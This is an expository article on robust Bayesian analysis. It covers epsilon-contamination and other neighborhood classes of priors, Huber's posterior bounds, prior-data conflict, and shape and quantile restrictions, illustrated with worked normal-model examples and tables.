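# Epsilon-contamination and neighborhood classes of priors in robust Bayesian analysis

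## Why statisticians replaced one prior with a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis measures how much the conclusions of a Bayesian analysis depend on inputs that nobody knows exactly. Most of the work concerns the prior distribution, which consists of the probabilities an analyst assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. An ordinary Bayesian analysis uses one prior and reports one answer, while a robust analysis finds the answer under every prior in a set and reports the lowest and the highest.

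### An analysis with one prior

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity θ and gives a reading X that is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, written X ~ N(θ, 1). Before the measurement, an expert thinks θ is probably not far from 0 and expresses this opinion as N(0, 2). This single distribution is the base prior, π0.

The sampling model gives the observed reading x a density f(x|θ) for each possible θ. Viewed as a function of θ, with x held at its observed value, that density is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it has total mass one:

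π(θ|x) = f(x|θ) π(θ) / m(x|π), where m(x|π) = ∫ f(x|θ) π(θ) dθ.

The result is the posterior distribution, the analyst's opinion about θ after seeing the data. The divisor m(x|π) is the marginal likelihood, the density of the observed data under the prior and the sampling model together.

In the example, the marginal and posterior distributions both have closed forms. The reading X is θ plus an independent error, so their variances add and the marginal distribution of X is N(0, 3). The reciprocal of the posterior variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the prior and measurement variances, 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so the posterior variance is 2/3. The measurement accounts for two thirds of that sum and the prior mean is 0, so the posterior mean is two thirds of the observed reading x, and the posterior is N(2x/3, 2/3).

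A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Here it extends 1.96 × √(2/3) = 1.60 to either side of the posterior mean. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, used two readings from this model. The interval is (−0.93, 2.27) for x = 1 and (0.40, 3.60) for x = 3.

The two intervals have the same width, although the base prior made the second reading much less likely (the marginal density is 0.195 at x = 1 and 0.051 at x = 3). With a normal prior and a normal likelihood, the width does not depend on the data. A reading of 10 would give the interval (5.07, 8.27), which is just as narrow and does not contain 10. Whether anyone should believe that interval depends on the far tails of the base prior, about which experts can say little.

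### Two priors that fit the same expert

Nobody can state a whole distribution from memory. An expert answers a few questions, and the analyst then picks a convenient curve that fits the answers. In 1985 the statistician James Berger published an example of what can go wrong, which Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, a set of lecture slides, uses to motivate the whole subject. The expert puts the median of θ at 0 and the quartiles at −1 and 1, so that half of the probability lies between −1 and 1. The expert also believes that the density is symmetric and unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. The normal distribution N(0, 2.19) meets this description. So does the Cauchy distribution C(0, 1), a bell-shaped curve with far heavier tails. With X ~ N(θ, 1) as before, the two priors give these posterior means:

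| Reading x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy(0, 1) prior | 0 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 4.09 | 9.80 |
| N(0, 2.19) prior | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.09 | 6.87 |

For readings up to 2, the choice of prior hardly matters. At 4.5, the two answers differ by one standard deviation of the measurement, and at 10 by almost three.

The formula for the posterior mean shows the cause. When the measurement error is normal with variance 1, the posterior mean equals the reading x plus the slope of log m(x|π) at x. Under the normal prior, m is the density of N(0, 3.19) and the slope is −x/3.19, so the correction always removes 31% of the reading. Under the Cauchy prior, m(x) falls off roughly like 1/(1 + x²) once x is large, so the slope is close to −2x/(1 + x²), which is −0.42 at x = 4.5 and −0.20 at x = 10. The correction therefore shrinks as x grows, and the posterior mean stays close to a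 surprising reading.

The Cauchy and normal priors both match the expert's answers exactly, so those answers cannot show which behavior is right. The Cauchy prior puts about 6% of its probability on values of θ more than 10 away from zero, while the normal prior puts about one part in 70 billion there.

One remedy is to use the Cauchy prior. *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) includes priors with flat tails among the "inherently robust procedures" it surveys. But this is a new assumption, and it could be a bad one. For example, an expert with solid physical reasons for thinking that θ cannot reach 10 should distrust the instrument when it reads 10. Another remedy is to repeat the analysis with a handful of priors and compare the results, which Ruggeri calls informal sensitivity analysis. This takes little work, but it can miss a prior that fits the expert's answers equally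 well and gives a different result. "Local" methods compute the effect of infinitesimally small changes to the base prior, so they don't show what a change of realistic size would do. Global sensitivity analysis, the approach that became central to the field, considers every prior that meets a stated description and looks for the smallest and largest results those priors give.

### Classes of priors and posterior ranges

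A class of priors, sometimes called a credal set, is the set of prior distributions over which the analysis takes a minimum and a maximum. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any prior in the class gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The posterior range of a quantity, such as the mean of θ or the probability that θ exceeds some limit, is the interval from its lowest to its highest posterior value over the class.

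One example is the class of normal priors with mean 0 and variance v between 1 and 4, which includes the base prior N(0, 2). Before the measurement, the probability that θ exceeds 2 is 0.02 under the narrowest prior and 0.16 under the widest, so these are its lower and upper probabilities. After a reading of 3, the posterior is N(3v/(1 + v), v/(1 + v)), and the probability that θ exceeds 2 ranges from 0.24 to 0.67. The base prior alone gives one half. An engineer who must act if θ probably exceeds 2 can see from this range that the decision depends on the prior variance, which the base prior alone would not show.

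The conclusion is robust if the range is narrow, which is how Bose defines robustness in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*. If the range is wide, the analyst can question the expert further to shrink the class, or collect more data.

However, a narrow range of posterior means is reassuring only if the class of priors is broad enough. At x = 10, the class of normal priors gives posterior means from 5 to 8, while the Cauchy prior, which also fitted the beliefs of Berger's expert, gives 9.80. Varying the normal prior's variance between 1 and 4 cannot produce that answer, because every prior in the class has the same kind of tail. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, names this as the main weakness of parametric classes, which vary a few numbers in a fixed formula. They are simple to compute with and explain, but they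 may be too narrow.

Statisticians therefore became interested in neighborhood classes, which contain all priors that are close to the base prior in a stated sense, whatever their formula. The best known is the ε-contamination class, which consists of all priors (1 − ε)π0 + εq, where π0 is the base prior and the contamination q ranges over a stated set of distributions. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. With ε = 0.1, nine tenths of the prior mass is distributed according to π0, and the remaining tenth can follow any q in the set.

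Pericchi lists Berger's four requirements for a good class of priors: it should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. These requirements conflict. A class that fixes only the probabilities of a few intervals suits the way experts talk, but it admits very wild priors and makes little sense in higher dimensions unless the analyst also restricts their shape. A class that puts lower and upper limits on the prior density is convenient to compute with, but few people can say what the limits should be. Ruggeri adds that the class should contain no unreasonable priors, and complains that mathematical convenience has shaped many classes more than ease of elicitation. His example of a useless class with an easily computed range is the ε-contamination class that allows every possible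 contaminating distribution q.

### Two readings of a class

Ruggeri's complaint depends on the assumption that each prior in the class ought to be believable. In a 1991 paper on robust credible intervals, Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley distinguished this assumption from another that leads to much the same calculations.

Under the individual reading, a class is a collection of priors, each of which the expert could reasonably hold. The expert's opinion is vague enough to fit several distributions, so the analyst checks whether the choice among them matters. Under the collective reading, only the class as a whole represents belief, through its upper and lower probabilities, and the plausibility of any one member is irrelevant. Pericchi describes the aim as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors".

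One example in the 1991 paper is the class of all double exponential priors with the same standard deviation τ. Each prior is two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak at a center μ, which can be any number. Hardly anyone measuring a quantity near zero would accept the prior centered at one million, but the class as a whole expresses near-ignorance of where θ lies, because it allows the mean of θ to be any number before the data are seen.

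The class still yields a useful answer after the reading. For X ~ N(θ, 1) and τ = √2, which gives every member the same variance as the base prior N(0, 2), the logarithm of each prior density has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its peak. No member can therefore move the posterior mean more than 1 away from the reading, and the posterior range is x − 1 to x + 1, whether x is 1 or 10. In the class of normal priors with variances from 1 to 4, by contrast, the posterior means run from x/2 to 4x/5, a width of 0.3 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 10. Pericchi makes the general point that neighborhood classes give wider ranges when the data conflict with the base prior, while classes with no preferred location cannot, because there is nothing for the data to conflict with.

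What counts as a good argument for the size of a class depends on how the class is interpreted. If it represents one expert's opinion, it should contain only priors the expert could hold. Including a contamination that puts all its mass on a single point is then a flaw if the expert would reject it, even if it barely affects the bounds. The choice of ε is a judgment about the error in the expert's stated opinion, so ε should shrink as the expert answers more questions.

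On the collective reading, an analyst chooses the size of the class by checking whether the resulting bounds are suitably cautious. In the double exponential class, this means choosing τ. The posterior range has width 2√2/τ, so halving τ doubles it. An analyst can defend much larger classes this way, and could even defend an ε above one half if the bounds were cautious and still narrow enough to be useful. If ε instead described an expert's error, a value above one half would mean that most of the base prior might be wrong, which would leave little reason to elicit it.

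Philosophers also disagree about what the set stands for. The *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imprecise probabilities contrasts the statistician I. J. Good with the philosopher Isaac Levi. Good is usually credited with the view that a person has exact probabilities inside a "black box" and can observe them only through rough comparisons, such as that one event is likelier than another. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that he fully held this view. Levi held that the set can itself be the state of belief, because the evidence may not warrant any exact number. If the black box view is right, patient questioning of an expert should narrow the class. On Levi's view, the expert may have no exact probability to report, so only more evidence about θ will help.

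### Origins of the field

Good argued in the 1950s that vague prior information calls for more than one prior, and he developed the idea in a 1962 essay, *Subjective probability as the measure of a non-measurable set*. Peter Huber had introduced the mathematics of contamination in non-Bayesian statistics to describe data with outliers, where a small share of the observations comes from an arbitrary distribution. In 1973 he applied it to priors and studied the range of posterior probabilities when the contamination is arbitrary.

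Eight years later, DeRoberts (spelled DeRobertis in most later papers) and Hartigan published *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*. They instead described partial prior knowledge by a lower and an upper measure, L and U, and allowed every prior measure between them. Bayes' theorem turns such an interval of prior measures into a similar interval of posterior measures.

Berger revived Good's idea in a long 1984 essay, which Sivaganesan credits with laying the foundation of the robust Bayesian view. Two years later, Berger wrote that a statistical answer is good only if it is close to the Bayesian answer under any reasonable sampling model and any reasonable prior. Lavine (1987) took this requirement as a starting point in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. Workshops followed in Milan in 1992 and Rimini in 1995, with Berger's overview appearing between them. Rios Insua and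 Ruggeri (2000) edited a volume that collected the results of this active period. The volume's stated purpose was to determine how the prior, the sampling model and the loss function (the penalty the analyst assigns to each possible error) affect the output of a Bayesian analysis.

Most of the papers still dealt with the prior. Ruggeri gave practical reasons: the prior is the part of Bayesian analysis that critics attack, computations are easier for the prior than for the sampling model, and classes of likelihoods are hard to interpret. Pericchi conceded that imprecision in the sampling model typically matters more than imprecision in the prior, but thought model selection and hypothesis tests were better ways to deal with it.

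## Mixing the base prior with an arbitrary distribution

In the ε-contamination class that Huber studied in 1973, the contamination q in (1 − ε)π0 + εq can be any probability distribution over the possible values of θ, such as a normal, a Cauchy, or a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single value. Berger and Berliner study this class and two others that restrict the shape of the priors. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, gives two other names for it, the gross error model and the linear-vacuous mixture.

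### What the class contains

Each prior in the class gives an event A probability (1 − ε)π0(A) + εq(A). If A is neither impossible nor certain, q(A) can be as low as 0 or as high as 1, so the lower probability of A is (1 − ε)π0(A) and the upper probability is (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε. The difference between them is ε for every such event.

With the base prior N(0, 2) and ε = 0.1, the probability that θ > 2 is 0.079 under the base prior and ranges from 0.071 to 0.171 over the class. For θ > 10, the base probability is less than one in a trillion, but the upper probability is still 0.1. Every possible event has a prior upper probability of at least ε, so an analyst who chooses ε = 0.1 cannot also claim that some extreme value of θ has a prior probability of at most one in a thousand, however good the evidence.

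These upper probabilities also determine which priors belong to the class. A distribution is in the class exactly when it gives no event A a probability greater than (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε, which is a special case of a condition Buja uses to describe a slightly more general family. For priors with a density, this means that the density never falls below 1 − ε times the base density, but it can rise above the base density by any amount.

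The class therefore excludes some priors, even though the contaminating distribution can be arbitrary. When the base prior is N(0, 2), the class includes N(0, 4) only if ε is at least 0.29, because N(0, 4) has a lower peak. The narrower prior N(0, 1) is excluded for every ε below 1 because its tails are too thin. In Berger's example of two priors that fit the same expert, an analyst who starts from N(0, 2.19) needs ε of at least 0.42 to include the Cauchy prior.

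### Huber's bounds

Let P0 be the posterior probability of A under the base prior, and write m0 for the marginal likelihood m(x|π0). Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of A under a contaminated prior:

π(A|x) = [(1 − ε)m0 P0 + ε ∫_A f(x|θ) q(dθ)] / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε ∫ f(x|θ) q(dθ)].

Now divide the top and bottom by (1 − ε)m0. Let a be the resulting contribution of q from inside A, and b its contribution from outside A:

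a = ε/[(1 − ε)m0] × ∫_A f(x|θ) q(dθ), and b is the same expression integrated over the values outside A.

The posterior probability becomes

π(A|x) = (P0 + a)/(1 + a + b).

It rises with a and falls with b. To make it as large as possible, put all of q inside A, so that b = 0. What remains is 1 − (1 − P0)/(1 + a), which is largest when a is largest. The integral in a is now an average of the likelihood over q, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. A point mass on the value in A with the highest likelihood reaches that limit. The upper probability is therefore

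[(1 − ε)m0 P0 + ε max_A f(x|θ)] / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε max_A f(x|θ)].

For the lower probability, put all of q outside A, so that a = 0, and concentrate it on the best-fitting value there:

(1 − ε)m0 P0 / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε max_{outside A} f(x|θ)].

Sometimes no value attains the maximum. If A is a closed interval, for example, the best position outside A is just beyond an endpoint, and the formula gives a limit that priors in the class can approach arbitrarily closely. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) attribute these bounds to Huber and prove them this way in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*.

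The extremes are point masses for a more general reason. Any q is a weighted average of point masses, and q enters the top and bottom of the posterior formula only through integrals. The answer under q therefore lies between the lowest and highest answers that those point masses would give individually. The same argument applies to the posterior mean. *Range of posterior measures for priors with arbitrary contaminations* (1988) studies both the posterior mean and the posterior variance.

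The posterior mean shifts most when the contamination sits at a point far from the base posterior mean but close enough to the observation to keep some weight, which is generally not the best-fitting point. Lavine illustrates this trade-off with a success probability θ that is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, with prior probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After one failure, the predicted chance of success on the next trial is 0.129. Moving the prior mass on θ = 0.8 to θ = 0.9 lowers the prediction to 0.122, because the failure counts more heavily against 0.9. In the normal example with ε = 0.1, the posterior mean ranges from 1.88 to 2.69 at x = 3, and from 5.1 to 14.6 at x = 10. The second range includes the Cauchy answer of 9.80.

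Huber's formulas give nothing useful if the likelihood is unbounded. For example, given a single reading from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the likelihood grows without bound as the mean approaches the reading and the variance approaches zero. Under Walley's convention for such cases, any event that excludes these parameter values has lower probability zero, however small ε is.

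Huber called his paper *The use of Choquet capacities in statistics*. A Choquet capacity generalizes probability and need not be additive. Here, the prior upper probabilities of A and its complement sum to 1 + ε. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, later derived posterior bounds for capacities in general and applied them to several other sets of priors.

### The 95% interval with ε = 0.1

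Under the base prior N(0, 2), the 95% credible intervals were (−0.93, 2.27) at x = 1 and (0.40, 3.60) at x = 3. Each interval contains its reading, so the best-fitting value inside is θ = x, where the likelihood is 0.3989. The best-fitting value outside lies just beyond the upper endpoint, which is the endpoint nearer to the reading. With ε = 0.1, Huber's bounds work out as follows:

| | x = 1 | x = 3 |
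|---|---|---|
| Base term, 0.9 × m(x\|π0) | 0.17547 | 0.04625 |
| Part of the base term inside the interval (95%) | 0.16670 | 0.04394 |
| 0.1 × highest likelihood inside | 0.03989 | 0.03989 |
| 0.1 × highest likelihood outside | 0.01788 | 0.03332 |
| Upper probability | (0.16670 + 0.03989)/(0.17547 + 0.03989) = 0.959 | (0.04394 + 0.03989)/(0.04625 + 0.03989) = 0.973 |
| Lower probability | 0.16670/(0.17547 + 0.01788) = 0.862 | 0.04394/(0.04625 + 0.03332) = 0.552 |

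Under the base prior, both intervals have posterior probability 95%. Over the class, that probability ranges from 0.862 to 0.959 at x = 1 and from 0.552 to 0.973 at x = 3. The second range is more than four times as wide as the first, although the base prior, ε and the accuracy of the instrument are the same.

Most of the difference comes from the marginal likelihood, by which Bayes' theorem weights each part of the prior. Under the base prior, it is about a quarter as large at x = 3 as at x = 1, whereas a point mass near the reading fits about equally well wherever the reading falls. In the prior that produces the lower bound, the contamination has a prior probability of 10% in both cases, but its posterior probability is 9% at x = 1 and 42% at x = 3.

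The rest of the fall in the lower bound comes from the position of the interval. At x = 3, the base prior pulls the interval toward zero, so its upper endpoint is only 0.60 above the reading, compared with 1.27 at x = 1. A contamination just outside the interval therefore fits the data better than at x = 1. If only the marginal likelihood had changed, the lower bound would have fallen from 0.862 to 0.685. The shift in the interval lowers it further, to 0.552.

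A much smaller ε would offset the effect. At x = 3, the lower bound is 0.862 when ε is about 0.015. An analyst who considers ε = 0.1 a modest allowance for error at x = 1 might therefore judge the same ε very differently after a more surprising observation.

### Conflict between the prior and the data

Statisticians speak of prior-data conflict when the base prior made the observed data improbable. In the normal example, the ratio of the highest likelihood to the marginal likelihood measures how far the contamination can gain on the base prior. It has a simple form:

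max f(x|θ)/m(x|π0) = √3 × exp(x²/6).

This ratio is 1.7 at x = 0, 2.0 at x = 1, 7.8 at x = 3 and about 30 million at x = 10. The posterior probability of the 95% interval ranges from 0.902 to 0.958 at x = 0, from 0.259 to 0.987 at x = 4, and from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1 at x = 10.

Al-Labadi and Evans found that the same ratio controls how sensitive several Bayesian inferences are to a small contamination of the prior. They compared it with a separate check for conflict: the probability, under the base prior and the sampling model, of data at least as improbable as the data observed. A small value signals conflict. Their examples used samples of 20 observations, half of them drawn to agree with the base prior and half drawn to contradict it:

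| Unknown quantity and base prior | Data | Conflict check | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution, N(0.5, 1) | average 0.26 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| Mean of a normal distribution, N(0.5, 1) | average 4.09 | 0.0005 | 2,097 |
| Success probability, beta(5, 20) | 3 successes | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Success probability, beta(5, 20) | 17 successes | 0.000006 | 46,396 |

Smooth contaminations, as well as point masses, can produce large ratios. For the sample with average 4.09, the contamination N(3, 1) predicts the data 261 times as well as the base prior does.

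Al-Labadi and Evans conclude that inferences are robust to small changes in the prior when there is no conflict, and may fail to be robust when there is. The restriction to small changes matters because, even with a ratio of 4.7, which they call modest, the contamination can still have 34% of the posterior probability when ε = 0.1. The ratio also partly reflects the amount of data, since 20 observations would give at least 4.6 even if their average equaled the prior mean.

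The conflict also does not have to be severe. In the one-reading example, the check gives 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.083 at x = 3. Few analysts would reject a prior because of a reading that, under that prior, would be matched or exceeded one time in twelve, yet the lower bound at x = 3 is already 0.552.

When a model has several unknown parameters, conflict between the prior and the data may affect only some of the conclusions. Al-Labadi and Evans considered a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. When the sample contradicted only the prior for the mean, the worst-case ratio was about 8 billion for the mean and 1.7 for the variance. When it contradicted only the prior for the variance, the ratios were 4.6 for the mean and about 40,000 for the variance. An analyst can therefore trace a lack of robustness to one part of the prior and reconsider that part.

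The posterior range also depends on the choice of interval. Al-Labadi and Evans proved that, among all sets with a given posterior probability of at least one half, the range is narrowest for the set of values whose probability the data raised the most. In the normal example, these are the values nearest to the reading. At x = 3, the interval (0.66, 5.34) is centered on the reading and has a posterior probability of 95% under the base prior, as does (0.40, 3.60). Its posterior probability ranges from 0.900 to 0.973 over the class, compared with 0.552 to 0.973 for (0.40, 3.60), but it is nearly one and a half times as long.

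This protection fails when the conflict is severe. At x = 10, the lower bound for the interval centered on the reading is still only 0.016. Al-Labadi and Evans caution that even the most robust procedure available may not be robust enough.

### The objection to point masses

Few experts would put a tenth of their probability on the single value 3.6001. Lavine wanted a class to contain almost no unreasonable priors, and the arbitrary contamination class fails that test. If the lowest answer comes from a prior that nobody could hold, the range seems to exaggerate the uncertainty.

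The exaggeration can be large. For the same base prior and ε, Sivaganesan calculated the range over a smaller class in which every prior has a single peak at zero. It was 0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3. The arbitrary class gives a range about 16 times as wide at x = 1 and about four times as wide at x = 3.

Banning point masses would not solve the problem, because very narrow densities give practically the same bounds. The bounds depend on how narrow the densities can be. If the contamination at x = 3 is spread evenly over an interval of length one, from 3.60 to 4.60, the posterior probability of the 95% interval is 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the point mass. The corresponding figures at x = 1 are 0.90 and 0.86. Spreading out the contamination makes the result less extreme, but at x = 3 it removes less than a quarter of the drop from 0.95, because most of that drop comes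 from placing the extra probability just outside the interval.

That position depends on the reading, which strengthens the objection. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that this kind of analysis calculates its bounds after the data arrive, so the worst prior changes with the data. The worst contamination at x = 3 is a point mass at 3.60. If the reading had been 1, that contamination would have lowered the probability of the corresponding interval only from 0.950 to 0.943. An expert who had to name a contamination in advance could not have chosen the worst one for every reading.

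A defender of the class can answer that nobody has to specify a contamination, because the analyst has admitted that a tenth of the prior probability could be anywhere, including the places that turn out to matter. The individual priors also need no defense if the class is read collectively. Walley uses the arbitrary contamination class without assuming that any prior in it is plausible, because he wants cautious bounds that hold up under repeated use. This defense does not help an analyst who presents the range as the set of answers that reasonable experts could give.

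A more practical reply is that the arbitrary class is useful when its posterior range is narrow. Any class that uses the same π0 and ε but restricts q is part of the arbitrary class, so its posterior range cannot be wider. If a decision requires only that the interval at x = 1 have a probability above 0.8, the bound of 0.862 is enough, whatever the shape of q. Pericchi makes a similar point about the class of all distributions, whose useful conclusions he calls "quite compelling and uncontroversial".

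His example is a 1987 result by Berger and Sellke about p-values. An analyst tests whether θ is exactly zero and obtains a reading of 1.96. The p-value is 0.05, meaning that a reading at least this far from zero would occur 5% of the time if θ were zero. The analyst gives θ = 0 a prior probability of one half and lets the other half follow any distribution. This is an arbitrary contamination class with ε = 1/2, whose base prior is a point mass at zero. The likelihood is 0.0584 at zero and at most 0.3989 elsewhere, so Huber's lower bound for θ = 0 is 0.0584/(0.0584 + 0.3989) = 0.128. Even the alternative that fits the data best leaves the hypothesis with a probability of nearly 13%, so it would be a mistake to read the p-value as a 5% chance that the hypothesis is true. Allowing extreme contamination strengthens this argument, because restricting the class to more reasonable distributions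 could only raise the bound.

Pericchi adds that such successes are rare, and that the class of all distributions usually gives posterior bounds of 0 and 1. A wide range is much less informative than a narrow one. The lower bound of 0.552 at x = 3 gives the analyst a reason to ask whether the expert would accept a prior that concentrates probability near 3.6, but it does not show that a reasonable prior would give the interval such a low probability.

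The range can also exclude results from ordinary priors outside the class. Suppose the engineer must act if θ probably exceeds 2. At x = 3, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 2 ranges from 0.33 to 0.73 over the class with ε = 0.1, but it is 0.24 under the thin-tailed prior N(0, 1).

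## Restricting the contamination by shape and quantiles

Restricting q can exclude the point masses that produce the widest posterior ranges. Berger and Berliner proposed restrictions on shape, and others added restrictions that preserve the probabilities an expert has assigned to a few intervals.

### Which contaminations to allow

Requiring only that q be unimodal does not help, because a narrow spike at 3.60 also has a single peak. The analyst must also specify the location of the peak, or mode, and the natural choice is the mode of the base prior, which is 0 in the normal example. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived posterior ranges for unimodal contaminations, with and without also requiring symmetry.

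Berger and Berliner also considered a looser condition, under which the whole prior (1 − ε)π0 + εq must be unimodal but q need not be. With the base prior N(0, 2) and ε = 0.1, the density 0.9π0 decreases on both sides of 0. The contamination can add enough probability away from 0 to make the prior density flat over an interval, as long as it does not create a second peak. Sivaganesan used this class with the mode of the whole prior fixed at 0. He also capped the height of the prior at its mode, to stop q from concentrating there, but the cap made little or no difference to his results.

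A quantile restriction does not fix the shape of the contamination q. The quartiles of N(0, 2) are −0.954 and 0.954, so a contamination with the same quartiles puts a quarter of its mass below −0.954, half between the quartiles and a quarter above 0.954. Every prior in the class has the expert's quartiles, whatever ε is, but the mass in each of the three intervals can still be concentrated at a single point. Moreno and Cano worked out the posterior ranges for classes of this kind in 1991.

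### Searching over uniform distributions

The computation for unimodal contaminations rests on a theorem that Khintchine published in 1938. If a density is symmetric about 0 and decreases on both sides, the area under its graph can be cut into thin horizontal slices, each a low rectangle centered on 0. The density is therefore a weighted average of uniform distributions on intervals (−w, w) of different widths, with a spike at 0 as the limiting case. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives a proof in terms of random variables, showing that any unimodal variable equals its mode plus a product UY, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is independent of U.

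These uniform distributions replace the point masses of the arbitrary class, so the analyst has to search over only one number, w.

If q is uniform on (−w, w), its marginal likelihood is

T(w) = [Φ(w − x) − Φ(−w − x)]/(2w),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). Let I(w) be the part of T(w) that comes from values of θ inside the event A. Then

π(A|x) = [(1 − ε)m0 P0 + ε I(w)] / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε T(w)].

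At x = 3, the 95% interval under the base prior is (0.40, 3.60). The interval's posterior probability is highest, at 0.958, when w = 3.60, because the uniform contamination on (−w, w) then reaches the upper endpoint without going past it. As w grows further, more of the contamination lies above the interval, which lowers the probability, but its density falls everywhere, which weakens its effect. The probability is lowest, at 0.913, when w = 5.2. If the contamination need not be symmetric, the analyst searches over uniforms that run from 0 to w or from −w to 0.

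Sivaganesan proved that when only the whole prior must be unimodal, the prior that gives an interval its highest posterior probability equals (1 − ε)π0 except on one stretch, where it is flat. The prior that gives the lowest probability has at most two flat stretches, one toward each end of the interval. Finding the maximum again requires a search over one number, while finding the minimum can require a search over three.

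### How much each restriction narrows the range

The following table gives the posterior range for the 95% interval in the normal example, with ε = 0.1:

| Restriction on q | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.552 to 0.973 |
| Whole prior unimodal, mode at 0 | 0.914 to 0.958 | 0.789 to 0.972 |
| q unimodal, mode at 0 | 0.942 to 0.958 | 0.887 to 0.964 |
| q symmetric and unimodal about 0 | 0.944 to 0.956 | 0.913 to 0.958 |
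| q has the quartiles of the base prior | 0.904 to 0.957 | 0.795 to 0.961 |

The ranges for a unimodal whole prior replace the much narrower ones that Sivaganesan published (0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3), which are wrong. At x = 1, he states that the prior that is flat from 0 to 1.81 gives the highest posterior probability. Its contamination adds 0.0356 to the marginal likelihood, all of it inside the interval, so the posterior probability is (0.1667 + 0.0356)/(0.1755 + 0.0356) = 0.958, which exceeds his stated maximum of 0.951.

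His printed formula divides the base prior's contribution by ε but not the contamination's, so the contamination has only a tenth of its proper weight. Combining this error with a marginal likelihood proportional to exp(−x²/3) instead of exp(−x²/6) reproduces all four published figures. The theorem about the shape of the extreme priors does not depend on either error.

With the correction, the arbitrary class gives a range a little over twice as wide as the unimodal class does at both readings, rather than 16 and four times as wide. Unimodality helps, but less than it first appeared to, and the lower bound at x = 3 is still only 0.789.

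That lower bound comes from a prior that is flat from 2.48 to 4.96. To put probability just above 3.60, this prior must also put some between 2.48 and 3.60, which raises the interval's posterior probability. Nearly half of the contamination's marginal likelihood comes from inside the interval, whereas the worst point mass contributes nothing there.

Fixing the quartiles does about as well at x = 3, even though it permits point masses. Only a quarter of the contamination can lie above 0.954, so no more than that can sit just above 3.60. Fixing the quartiles thus limits the damage by restricting how much of the contamination can go to each region, whereas unimodality does so by spreading the contamination out.

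None of the shape restrictions keeps the range of posterior probabilities narrow when the prior and the data conflict severely. At x = 10, the posterior probability of the base interval, (5.07, 8.27), ranges from 0.04 to almost 1 even over the symmetric unimodal class. Any uniform contamination wide enough to include the observation dominates the posterior, and the interval's probability then depends on where that uniform ends.

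### Classes that fix only quantiles

An analyst can also drop the base prior and admit every distribution that matches the expert's stated probabilities. Ruggeri reproduces an example that Berger and O'Hagan published in 1988. The expert divides the line at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and gives the six intervals the probabilities 0.08, 0.16, 0.26, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.08, which are those of N(0, 2). The reading is x = 1.5. The example compares the class of all priors with these probabilities with the class of unimodal priors that have them:

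| Interval for θ | Posterior probability under N(0, 2) | All matching priors | Unimodal matching priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.272 | 0.095 to 0.166 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.390 | 0.208 to 0.600 | 0.322 to 0.447 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.390 | 0.265 to 0.625 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
| Above 2 | 0.110 | 0 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.156 |

In the wider class, the posterior probability of the interval from 0 to 1 is largest when the prior puts the interval's entire 26% mass at θ = 1, where the likelihood is highest within the interval, and puts the mass of every other interval where the likelihood is lowest. The 8% above 2 moves toward infinity. The interval then contributes 0.0915 to a marginal likelihood of 0.1526, which gives a posterior probability of 0.600. A unimodal prior cannot concentrate mass at several separate points, so requiring unimodality shrinks the range to about a third of its former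 width.

However, the lower bound for values above 2 is still zero, because a unimodal prior can spread its last 8% so thinly over a very wide interval that almost none of it lies near the reading. Specifying six probabilities and requiring a single peak does not determine the shape of the far tail, which is also why the normal and Cauchy priors gave different results.

Constraints on averages have a similar weakness. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) notes that the mean and variance alone often give overly conservative bounds, with worst-case distributions that put all the probability on two points. Adding symmetry tightens the bounds, and adding unimodality tightens them further.

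Fixing more quantiles narrows the posterior range only if they are in the right place. In *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996) tested the hypothesis θ ≤ 0 with the base prior N(0, 2), fixed quartiles and ε = 0.2. At x = 1, their formula gives the hypothesis a posterior probability between 0.15 and 0.32, a width of 0.17 (their table gives 0.14). Contaminating only the middle interval already produces a width of 0.14, so extra quantiles in the tails could not reduce the width below that. Fixing the median at 0 as well reduces the width to 0.08, because contamination can no longer move freely across θ = 0.

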